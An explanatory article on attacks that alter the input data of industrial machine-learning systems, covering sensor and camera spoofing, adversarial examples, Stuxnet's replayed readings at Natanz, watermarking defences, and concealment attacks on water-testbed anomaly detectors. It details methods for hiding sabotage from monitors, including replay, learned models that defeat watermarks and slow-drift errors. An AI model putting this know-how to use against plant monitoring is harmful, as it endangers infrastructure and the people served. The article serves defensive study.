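# Protecting industrial AI systems against manipulated input data

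## How industrial AI systems take in data, and how an attacker can alter it

Factories and utilities use machine learning to inspect products, diagnose faults in machinery, monitor networks and process measurements for intruders, and stop machines when a person comes too close. These systems depend on outside data such as camera images, sensor readings, and vibration or current signals. In input-data manipulation, an attacker alters the data a model receives while it is in use to change its output, without modifying the model's code or parameters.

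Protecting industrial AI systems draws on operational technology (OT) security and adversarial machine learning. OT is programmable equipment that measures or moves physical things. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models, and it developed through work on spam filters and photographs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that machine-learning research concentrates on the model, while the Act regulates whole systems. A plant also depends on the whole path from the sensor to the valve or reject arm.

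### From a water tank to an alarm

In a water tank, for example, a sensor turns the water level into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs one part of the process, compares the signal with a set point and opens a valve or starts a pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a control loop, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The PLC also reports the reading to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which polls distant sites at fixed intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds, for example), shows operators the state of the plant and stores the readings in a database called the historian.

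The AI model often sits at this upper end. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an arrangement in which SCADA feeds a detector meant to detect tampering with the process. Preprocessing software scales the readings to a common range and stacks the latest time steps into a block. The model computes a score from the block, and a rule compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to send an operator an alarm.

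An attacker can tamper with the tank's sensor. This usually requires being on site, but NIST's OT guide notes that many smart devices accept new settings over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or WirelessHART, an industrial radio standard. Many of the asset-management systems that plants use to monitor equipment can also change a sensor's configuration remotely.

Further along, access to the plant network is enough to alter the data. Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level and most lack integrity checks, so a false reading looks the same on arrival as a true one. This is partly because field devices stay in service for decades, and new security features have to remain compatible with them. Erba and colleagues note that an attacker could plug a malicious device into the network, intercept the link to a remote substation, or take control of the PLC's own communications.

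The effect of a false value depends on where it enters the system. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) distinguishes spoofing before the controller from spoofing after it. If a reading is false when it reaches the PLC, the PLC acts on it and may keep filling a full tank. If the attacker changes the reading between the PLC and SCADA, the PLC's control is unaffected, but the monitor misses whatever the attacker is doing to the process. Replay attacks, which substitute recorded normal readings for the true ones, are of the second kind; the Stuxnet malware used one at the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran. An attacker can also leave the values unchanged and alter only when they arrive, as in the attack on network intrusion detectors described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026).

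The last part of the data's path runs through ordinary computers. An attacker could exploit software flaws in the historian or in the machine that runs the detector, which would work as well as tapping a cable and would not require entering the plant. Someone with that much access could also change the alarm threshold or send commands directly to a pump. That is conventional sabotage of the control system, and better model training does not protect against it.

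### From a part on a belt to a rejection

An image takes a similar route. Light falls on a part, a lens and an image sensor record the image, a link carries it to a computer, software crops and resizes it, a model scores it, and a PLC lets the part pass or pushes it off the belt.

The first place an attacker can alter the data is the scene itself. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) catalogues physical attacks that use printed patches, stickers, projected light, clothing and even sound. An adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern placed in the camera's view, requires no computer access, so a supplier or a worker on the line may have enough access to use one.

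Earlier researchers placed a translucent printed sticker on the camera lens, but a routine inspection would expose it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) replaces the sticker with a small scratch on the lens or its protective cover, which maintenance staff might notice but dismiss as accidental. The attacker needs physical access to the camera.

An attacker with network access can alter images on their way from the camera to the computer that receives them. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, attacked a camera that used GigE Vision, a standard for sending images over Ethernet that is also common in factories. The camera sent each uncompressed frame of 1936 by 1216 pixels as 263 numbered packets, plus one to open and one to close the frame. The traffic was neither encrypted nor signed. The standard leaves it to the receiver to check that the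 packets are in order, and one vendor's default software did not do so. From a compromised device on the same network, Peri and Wool inserted false stop signs and red lights into the stream, in some cases by changing less than a tenth of the frame. They tested the attack on a passenger car, not in a factory. An inspection line may well be easier to deceive, since good parts look much alike.

Many production lines use a smart camera, which combines the sensor, processing and output signals in one housing. The security firm Nozomi Networks found nine vulnerabilities in one such camera, the Cognex IS2000M-120, used for part inspection and barcode reading. An intruder able to intercept traffic on the same network segment, or a legitimate user with a restricted account, could take over the device completely and would then not need a specially altered image to manipulate the system. A person with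 limited access to the engineer's workstation could alter the camera's backup files, which contain the tasks it executes once an administrator restores them. Cognex plans no patches for the product. SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning on 18 September 2025.

### What a miss costs, and what a false alarm costs

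Many of these models are anomaly detectors, which train mostly on normal data and raise an alarm when new data look different. Plants favour them because normal data are plentiful, while examples of attacks are hard to collect without damaging equipment. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked is typical. A neural network learns to reproduce normal readings. For each sensor, the software calculates the residual, the difference between the measured and reproduced values, then averages the squared residuals. It raises an alarm when that average, smoothed over a short time window, exceeds a threshold, which its designers set at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal training data.

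Wherever the threshold is set, the detector will miss some real problems and raise some false alarms, and these mistakes affect different people. A missed defect leaves the factory inside a product and can lead to a complaint, a recall or an injury. A missed intrusion gives the attacker more time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) list infrastructure damage, financial loss and loss of life among the possible results. A false alarm affects the plant itself, which may scrap a sound part, stop a line or call out an engineer at night. False alarms also make operators trust the alarm less, which an attacker can exploit. NIST's OT guide lists alarm floods, in which false reports draw staff away from the real problem.

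Erba and colleagues tested their detector on data from WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore that supplied readings from 82 sensors every second. Before any attempt to conceal the attacks, the detector flagged 68% of the time steps that belonged to attacks and 1% of the normal ones. At one reading a second, that 1% comes to about 14 minutes of false alarms a day. On a second, simulated dataset, they could catch more attacks by changing the smoothing window, but this also caused more false alarms.

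To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one. Suppose four good parts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three defective ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the twelve pairs of one good and one defective part, eleven are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%. A strong attack can push the AUROC below 50%, which means the detector tends to rank defective parts as better than good ones.

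Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector's performance because it depends on the mix of cases. The power-system data that Anthi and colleagues used held 55,663 malicious records and 22,714 benign ones, so a rule that called everything an attack would have been right 71% of the time. Their two best classifiers did far better on clean data, but their performance fell by 16 and 20 percentage points when the researchers added altered records.

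### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines the usual terms. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning alters the data a model learns from. In a plant, evasion can lead to poisoning. If engineers retrain a detector on last month's readings, it learns to treat the false values that evaded it that month as normal operation. Most research on these attacks in industrial control systems has dealt with evasion, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

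A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Few real intruders would know this much, but white-box attacks are the right test for a defence because they show the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes less. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, Anthi and colleagues had the training data but did not know the target model.

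On the web, a black-box attacker can submit thousands of trial images and study the outputs. In a plant, each failed trial may set off an alarm, so Erba and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker who makes no trials. Their attacker recorded normal traffic, trained a separate neural network on it, and used that network to make abnormal readings look normal. If a detector relies on regularities that come from the plant's physics, anyone who can listen to the same traffic can probably learn them too.

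An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. According to NIST's taxonomy, many defences that looked strong against standard attacks failed against adaptive ones. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another group circumvented thirteen published defences. In their camera study, Peri and Wool proposed a defence that changes the width of each frame at random by a few pixels and checks that the returned image has the requested width. The best attack they tried had a 0.2% chance of showing a false stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. But they assumed that the attacker could not intercept the control channel, which carries the width requests. An adaptive attacker would target that channel first, so the result holds only as long as the channel stays private.

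### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, usually by a small calculated change to a normal input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define it formally as an input that changes the model's answer but not a human's, and that lies within a set distance of the original in human perception. Experimenters limit the change in advance with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most an attacker may change each input value. For images, they often express ε in brightness levels. With 256 levels per pixel, ε = 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to eight levels. For a tank sensor that covers 4 metres, scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 allows a change of up to 20 centimetres.

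Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest account of why such small changes work. Take a detector with a linear score:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the readings, the weights w set how much each one counts, and b is a constant. If the attacker may move every reading by at most ε, the best choice is to move each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The changes then all push the score the same way, and it moves by

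ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 50 sensors, each of weight 0.2, and ε = 0.05, altering one sensor moves the score by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and altering all fifty moves it by 0.5. If the alarm sounds above 0 and the true readings score 0.3, altering one sensor lowers the score only to 0.29, and the alarm still sounds. Altering all fifty lowers it to −0.2 and silences the alarm, although no reading has moved by more than a twentieth of its range.

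Random errors of the same size shift the score much less, because they mostly cancel. If each of the fifty readings moves by 0.05 in a random direction, the typical shift in the score is 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07. A plant that has tested its model against sensor noise has therefore learned little about deliberate manipulation. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images deliberately altered with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

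They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The weights are no longer constant, so the attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives for each input value the direction and rate at which the model's error grows. One step of size ε along the signs of the gradient is their fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), now a standard test, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

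x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ), starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x

L is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. α is the step size. Π is the projection that gives the method its name. It moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. To hide an abnormal state from a detector, the attacker replaces L with the anomaly score and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the fifty-sensor example, steps of α = 0.01 reach the limit after five rounds, and further steps change nothing because the score is linear. If the score is nonlinear, the later steps matter, and a single large step may overshoot.

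PGD needs the model's gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access or a substitute model that resembles the target. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used a 20-step version on product-inspection images and plotted the AUROC with ε at 0, 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The defended model's AUROC fell smoothly as ε increased. The paper takes this as a sign of real robustness, because defences that merely obscure the gradient tend to collapse abruptly at some ε. This is reasonable evidence, though an attack designed for the specific defence would be a harder test.

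### What sets plant data apart from web images

An attacker altering a web image usually controls every pixel and has unlimited time. An attacker in a plant is unlikely to have unlimited time or control over all the input data, and also has to keep the readings consistent with one another.

The plainest difference is that the attacker may control only some of the inputs. With ten of the fifty sensors and the same limit on each change, the attacker can shift the score by 0.1. But someone who has taken over a sensor may not care about keeping each change small. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) models this with two limits: the attacker may alter at most B sensors, and each altered reading may change by no more than its own bound, which can be infinite. Without such a bound, one sensor of weight 0.2 can move the score by 0.5 if its reading changes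 by 2.5, fifty times the earlier ε. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) cites a general rule that the smallest successful change, measured by its overall length, grows with the square root of the ratio of the number of inputs to the number of directions open to the attacker. An attacker with one sensor in fifty therefore needs a change about seven times as long as an attacker with all fifty.

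A simple range check should easily catch a large change to a sensor reading. But an attacker may need to alter only a few sensors. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) found an attack on a water-treatment process that an intruder could hide by altering one flow sensor. Which sensors an intruder can reach also depends on the layout of the plant. Erba and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can read and falsify all data, one who can read all traffic but falsify data from only one substation, and one who can read and falsify data from only one substation.

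Physical laws link the readings. At a pipe junction, the inflow equals the sum of the outflows, so an attacker who lowers one reading without changing the others creates a set of values that no working plant could produce. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) recovered linear relations like this from normal data at WADI and at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. These relations held almost exactly for new normal readings and failed for abnormal ones.

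In the fifty-sensor example, suppose a physical law fixes the total of the readings. Whatever the attacker adds to some readings must then be subtracted from others. Because every weight is 0.2, the effects on the score cancel, and the largest possible shift drops from 0.5 to zero. They cancel fully only because the weights are equal. If half the weights are 0.3 and half are 0.1, the largest possible shift is 0.5 without the law and 0.25 with it. Requiring the readings to be physically consistent limits the attack but seldom rules it out.

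Early work on power grids borrowed the fast gradient sign method from image research, but *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) concludes that applying it directly does not work. Alterations that obey the grid's physics and still pass as normal are much less effective. Unlike altered images, false readings injected into a grid are also meant to cause a physical effect, and each adjustment made to fool the detector may weaken that effect. Recorded datasets cannot show how serious that loss is. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), a study of altered SWaT recordings, acknowledges that the effect of such readings on the real process cannot be tested without the testbed.

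The remaining limit on the attacker is time, which is tighter in some processes than in others. The false value has to be ready before the next true one is due, which on a fast process can mean within 10 milliseconds. In the camera study by Peri and Wool, the attacker could not capture the current frame, alter it and send it on in time, and had to use material prepared from earlier frames. Water systems report data less often. WADI reports once a second and the simulated dataset once every 15 minutes, while the attacks by Erba and colleagues needed only milliseconds per time step, so the time limit gives a waterworks very little protection.

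## Replayed sensor readings at the Natanz enrichment plant

Stuxnet, the malware behind the replay attack at Natanz, was built to damage the plant's gas centrifuges. Anti-virus researchers discovered it in 2010, and it remains the best-documented case of an attacker hiding physical sabotage with old sensor readings. The attack didn't involve machine learning, as the false readings went to ordinary control logic, alarm routines and operators' screens. The case matters for industrial AI because a learned monitor usually gets its data from the same controllers, and an attacker who controls those data can hide sabotage from any monitor that relies on them. Replay works especially well against an anomaly detector because the readings were recorded during normal operation.

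### Twenty-one seconds of normal operation

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a rotor. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges in 15 stages formed a cascade. The rotors broke often, so Iran had built a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge and vented any excess pressure. Siemens S7-417 controllers ran the protection system, each serving up to six cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how an early version of Stuxnet used this system to attack the centrifuges. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's legitimate program and its electrical inputs and outputs. Until the attack began, it passed the signals through unchanged.

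The code first waited for the plant to settle. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013), an analysis for the security firm Symantec, lists the conditions. Among other things, the auxiliary valves had to stay unchanged for 300 successive snapshots, most pressure readings had to be in the expected range, and either one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them together for more than 297 days. The code then recorded 21 snapshots of the inputs, one second apart, and replayed them in a loop. The long wait probably helped the replay as well as the sabotage, because a short recording passes for current data only if the process is steady.

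While the recorded readings played, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It shut off both ends of the cascade and left the feed stage, where gas enters, fully open, so gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code allowed the pressure to rise to five times its normal level, at which the gas could turn solid. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early and took care to avoid a catastrophe that would have given them away.

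Replaying the controller's inputs was not enough, because separate pressure controllers, one per stage, would still have opened the exhaust valves. Langner thinks, though not with certainty, that the code falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers would treat any pressure as normal. McDonald and colleagues found that the code also opened valves in one cascade to get a genuine low-pressure reading, which it replayed later.

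The false values therefore entered the system earlier than in a replay between PLC and SCADA. The legitimate program on the controller kept running, but it used the looped readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. As a result, neither the plant's automatic protection nor its operators could detect the actual conditions.

### The rotor-speed attack and what it damaged

A later version of Stuxnet, which Langner dates to 2009, attacked the rotor speeds through a smaller controller. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) reports that the code recorded for about 13 days and then raised the drive frequency to 1,410 hertz. About 27 days later it dropped the frequency to 2 hertz and brought it back up to 1,064. Langner gives matching figures in revolutions per minute. The speed rose from a normal 63,000 to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and in the next attack it fell to 120 and rose again,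 which took fifty minutes.

The two analyses disagree about how the display stayed normal. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, the malware recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens' monitoring software, through altered library functions. Langner calls the claim that this attack used a replay the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the code suspended the legitimate program, and the last normal speeds stayed in the controller's memory, where the monitoring software read them. The two accounts may concern different machines, since Langner discusses the controller and the *Stuxnet Dossier* discusses the Windows computer that queries it. Either method would have worked, because rotor speed is constant in normal operation and operators expect the number to stay the same. Langner adds that it is unclear whether WinCC monitored the drives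 at Natanz at all.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), the Institute for Science and International Security reported that between November 2009 and late January 2010 one module at the plant had a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades. The timing fits the rotor-speed attack, but centrifuges of this type broke at rates of up to ten per cent a year anyway, and Langner points out that the problems visible in 2009 inspection reports could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues are also unsure whether the valve attack succeeded.

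Some evidence of the attack did not pass through the hijacked controllers. Langner notes that staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. A program that looked for repeated blocks of data could also have detected the 21-second replay loop, because noisy readings from many sensors almost never repeat exactly. An attacker can evade this check with a longer recording.

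### A secret signal in the control commands

In 2009, a year before the discovery of Stuxnet, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking, a defence that also works against long recordings. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compared the attack to intruders replaying old security camera footage. Watermarking adds a small random signal to the commands that the controller sends to the plant. A replayed reading is detectable because it shows the plant's response to an old signal instead of the latest one. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, liken this to a challenge-response protocol, in which the random signal is the challenge and the sensor reading is the response.

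A tank with one sensor shows the mathematics. Let x(k) be the distance of the water level from its set point at step k, u(k) the controller's adjustment, and w(k) a random disturbance with variance σ²:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The sensor measures the level exactly. The controller pushes the level back towards the set point and adds a watermark d(k), a fresh random number with mean zero and variance Q:

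u(k) = −L·x(k) + d(k)

The controller can predict the next reading as a·x(k) + u(k), using a, the current reading x(k) and its own command u(k). The residual here is the next reading minus this prediction. In normal operation it equals w(k) and has variance σ².

Now an attacker replays a recording x′, made while the same controller was running with an older watermark d′ and older disturbances w′. The recorded readings obey

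x′(k+1) = (a − L)·x′(k) + d′(k) + w′(k)

The controller takes x′(k) for the current level, computes its command from it with today's watermark, and predicts (a − L)·x′(k) + d(k). Subtracting the prediction from the replayed reading leaves

residual = w′(k) + d′(k) − d(k)

These three terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ² + 2Q. Without a watermark, Q is zero and the residual has variance σ², as in normal operation, so no threshold on the residual can distinguish a replay from normal operation. The only trace is a possible jump when the recording starts or loops.

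The same watermark disturbs the tank. With no attack under way, the level follows x(k+1) = (a − L)·x(k) + d(k) + w(k), and its long-run variance is

(σ² + Q) / (1 − (a − L)²)

which grows in proportion to σ² + Q. The table works this out for a = 1 and L = 0.5. The detector adds up 20 squared residuals, divides the sum by σ², and raises an alarm above 37.6, a threshold that gives a false alarm in 1% of normal windows if the disturbances follow a normal distribution.

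| Watermark variance Q | Residual variance under replay | Chance that a 20-reading window catches the replay | Variance of the level in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | 1% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.25σ² | 1.5σ² | about 20% | 1.67σ² |
| σ² | 3σ² | about 90% | 2.67σ² |

A watermark as strong as the natural disturbances catches most replays within 20 readings, but it doubles the variance of the level even when there is no attack. A plant that can wait longer for an alarm can use a weaker watermark. With Q = 0.25σ² and the same rate of false alarms, a window of 100 readings raises the chance of catching the replay from 20% to roughly 74%.

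Real processes have many linked variables and noisy sensors, so the controller has to estimate their state with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from the plant model with each new measurement. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) shows that, in general, the usual detector is useless against replay if errors in the filter's estimate die away while it runs on replayed data. If those errors grow, the detector will eventually catch the replay without a watermark. In the common case where they die away, adding a watermark raises the expected detection score, and control performance again worsens in proportion to the watermark's strength. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) examines how to design the watermark to get the most detection for a given loss of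 control performance.

Yaghooti and colleagues found that the sampling rate also affects detection. Faster sampling normally improves control, but it makes each measurement noisier, and when sampling is very fast the noise hides the response to the watermark. Very slow sampling worsens control and also lowers the detection rate. Designers therefore have to choose the sampling period and the watermark's strength together. The researchers illustrated their method with a simulated drone.

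### Watermarking on a water testbed

Ahmed and colleagues tried the method on real equipment at the WADI testbed, where their attacker stole water and hid the leak by replaying normal readings. In earlier experiments there, an attacker escaped detection by replaying every sensor and actuator signal that the detector used.

To create the watermark, Ahmed and colleagues overrode the controllers of the inlet valves at six consumer tanks and set the valves to random positions between 25% and 45% open. A model of the plant predicted the flow, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistical test checked whether a batch of residuals (the differences between measured and predicted flow) had the distribution expected with or without the watermark. With batches of 10 readings, the test detected between 53% and 88% of the replays, depending on the tank. With 250 readings, it detected all of them at five tanks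 and 71% at the sixth, which rose to 81% with 500 readings.

The replayed data was recorded without a watermark, which makes the test easier than the real problem. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not consider an attacker who records readings while the watermark is running. They argue that such an attacker could learn the general pattern but could not predict the next random value.

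The equipment also restricted the signal. Below about 20% open, changing the valve position hardly altered the flow, and above 45% the flow was already close to its maximum. The valve had to hold each position long enough for the flow to settle. Moving the valve often uses energy and wears it, but moving it less often gives an attacker more time to study the pattern. Equipment that can only be on or off, such as the centrifuge isolation valves at Natanz, cannot make small random adjustments.

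### Attackers who defeat the watermark

Watermarking works as long as the attacker cannot determine the current random signal and its effect. An attacker who can read the commands on the network and knows the plant model can determine both. In the tank example, such an attacker discards the recording and simulates the tank instead, feeding the simulation the controller's true commands, including the watermark. The false readings then have a residual variance of exactly σ², however strong the watermark is.

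*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) showed that an attacker does not need to know the plant model beforehand. The attacker can listen to commands and readings, then use an adaptive filter to learn how the plant responds and separate the watermark from the rest of the command. The paper reports 500 simulations on a simplified version of a standard chemical-plant benchmark. In the median run, the detector raised an alarm at more than 90% of time steps when the attacker only replayed readings, but at about 20% when the attacker also learned the model.

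The proposed remedy is to keep changing the distribution of the random signal so that the attacker's filter cannot adapt in time. On a small simulated system, switching among three probability distributions every 7 time steps gave better detection than switching every 20. This slows an attacker who has to learn how the plant behaves from its network traffic, but it should do little against one who already has a good model, as Stuxnet's developers apparently did.

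An attacker can also leave the true readings in place and add a slowly growing error, so the data still contain the plant's live response to the watermark. In the tank example with σ = 1 centimetre, an error that grows by a millimetre per reading raises the average squared residual by only 1%. After 100 readings the sensor is wrong by 10 centimetres, and the controller has moved the real level almost that far from its set point. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues list such gradual attacks among those that can escape a detector if the false data fit the plant's dynamics.

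A more basic limit is that Mo and Sinopoli's design puts the detector with the controller, so both must be trustworthy, and Stuxnet ran its code on the controller itself. A watermark could have exposed the plain 21-second loop if a separate machine had generated the signal and checked the response. But malware with full control of the PLC could have read the watermark as it arrived and altered the false readings to match.

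*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, treats watermarking as one of several methods in which the defender deliberately changes the system. It shows that passive monitoring can fail against an attacker who knows the system model and can access some of the inputs and outputs. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) covers plants with several sensors and actuators. The actuators inject random signals to identify sensors that report false data, then stop using those sensors' data for control. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) adds a randomly delayed copy of the controller's state estimate instead of independent noise. The paper presents this as promising for both detection and control performance, but the analysis is difficult and still basic.

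Detectors that learn the relations between sensors offer some protection without a watermark. Erba and colleagues found that replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the signals. Stuxnet avoided that problem by replaying the controller's whole input area. Cryptographic protection of the network would stop an attacker who only taps the line, but not malicious code running on the controller.

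### Later attacks and the missing AI case

Since Stuxnet, attackers have falsified plant readings with much cruder methods. In January 2024, an attack cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for about two days in freezing weather. That July, the security firm Dragos linked the attack to malware it named FrostyGoop, which sends commands over Modbus, a common industrial protocol without authentication. The attackers installed older firmware that the utility could not monitor. They also made the heating controllers report inaccurate measurements, which directly caused the system to malfunction, whereas the false readings at Natanz concealed the damage.

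In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that intruders had accessed control equipment exposed to the internet. They had tampered with pressure values at a water utility, set off false alarms by manipulating a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, and changed the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo. These attacks did not require a model of the process or a recording of its normal state.

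There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker altering the inputs of an industrial AI model in the field. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that fools a detector produces no alarm, and investigators may blame the damage on worn equipment, as the engineers at Natanz could easily have done. Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but according to Langner no anti-virus company understood it at the time. Its valve attack became public years later, and only because the later, more conspicuous version had drawn attention to the code.

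Company surveys are better evidence of readiness than of attacks. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small, covered many sectors besides manufacturing and is now six years old. A company without such tools would also struggle to tell a manipulated input from an ordinary model error, so a low number of reported attacks in any such survey is hard to interpret.

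## Hiding an attack from anomaly detectors at a water-treatment testbed

Many experiments on deceiving industrial anomaly detectors use recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT makes about 19 litres of drinking water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis. A PLC runs each stage and reports to a SCADA system, as in a full-sized plant.

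For the public dataset, the researchers ran SWaT continuously for eleven days and recorded 51 sensor and actuator signals every second. The plant ran normally for the first seven days, and the researchers carried out 36 attacks over the last four. About 12% of the 449,919 records from those four days belong to an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes one attack in which the reported level of the raw-water tank rose by a millimetre every second. The false level was meant to make the PLC drain the tank, which could damage the pump.

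### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Reconstruction-based detectors often use an autoencoder, a neural network that reproduces its input through a middle layer that usually holds fewer values than the input. The network cannot copy the readings, so it has to learn how they are related, such as that a tank's level rises while the inlet valve is open and water is flowing in. When new readings break these relations, the residuals (the differences between the input and its reconstruction) grow.

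For n readings x₁ to xₙ and reproduced values x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the detector computes the average squared error

E = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²] / n

and compares it, smoothed over the time window, with the threshold θ.

Suppose a tank has four signals, inflow, valve, pump and level, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the network is normally off by 0.05 on each, E is 0.0025, and θ might be 0.01. An attacker then overfills the tank, so the level reads 0.9 when the network predicts about 0.5 from the other signals. E rises to (0.4² + 3 × 0.05²) / 4, or about 0.042, and the alarm sounds if E stays above θ. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to report a level near 0.5.

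Averaging over many sensors weakens the alarm. With 82 signals instead of four, the same abnormal level raises E only from 0.0025 to about 0.0044. Averaging over a time window delays the alarm. If E jumps from near zero to twice the threshold, a 60-second window delays the alarm by about 30 seconds. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues used avoids the dilution across sensors by taking the largest residual instead of the average, but it raises an alarm only if that residual stays above the threshold for the whole window.

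### Changing the readings until the alarm stays silent

Erba and colleagues attacked an averaging detector. Their recordings came from WADI, a testbed at the same university as SWaT, and from BATADAL, a simulated water network built for an attack-detection competition. They assumed an intruder who is already disturbing the process, for example by opening a valve, and who alters the readings between the PLCs and SCADA. The recordings contained 15 such disturbances on WADI and 14 on BATADAL, and the researchers changed the reported values only during them. They measured recall, the share of time steps during disturbances that the detector flags.

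The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the detector, including its threshold, and tests values on the copy before sending them. For each new set of readings, the attacker's program finds the signal with the largest residual, tries values from that signal's normal range and keeps the one that lowers E the most. It then repeats this with whichever signal now has the largest residual. The program stops when E is below the threshold. On WADI, it also stops after 300 changes or 40 failed attempts at an improvement. Unlike PGD, it needs no gradient. Because the program stops as soon as E is low enough, E tends to end up close to the threshold. An operator who secretly set the real threshold a little lower would probably catch many of the manipulated readings.

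The black-box attacker passes the true readings through another autoencoder and sends the output to SCADA, without running any trials on the detector. This autoencoder is trained only on recorded normal traffic, so it pulls abnormal readings back towards normal combinations. Its hidden layers are two to four times as wide as its input, which hid anomalies better in trials than the usual narrow middle. A final step rounds each pump's status to on or off and sets the speed of a stopped pump to zero. For WADI, training took about eight minutes on a laptop.

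The table gives recall on WADI after concealment (it was 0.68 before), with a replay of old readings for comparison.

| Signals the attacker can change | Replay | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

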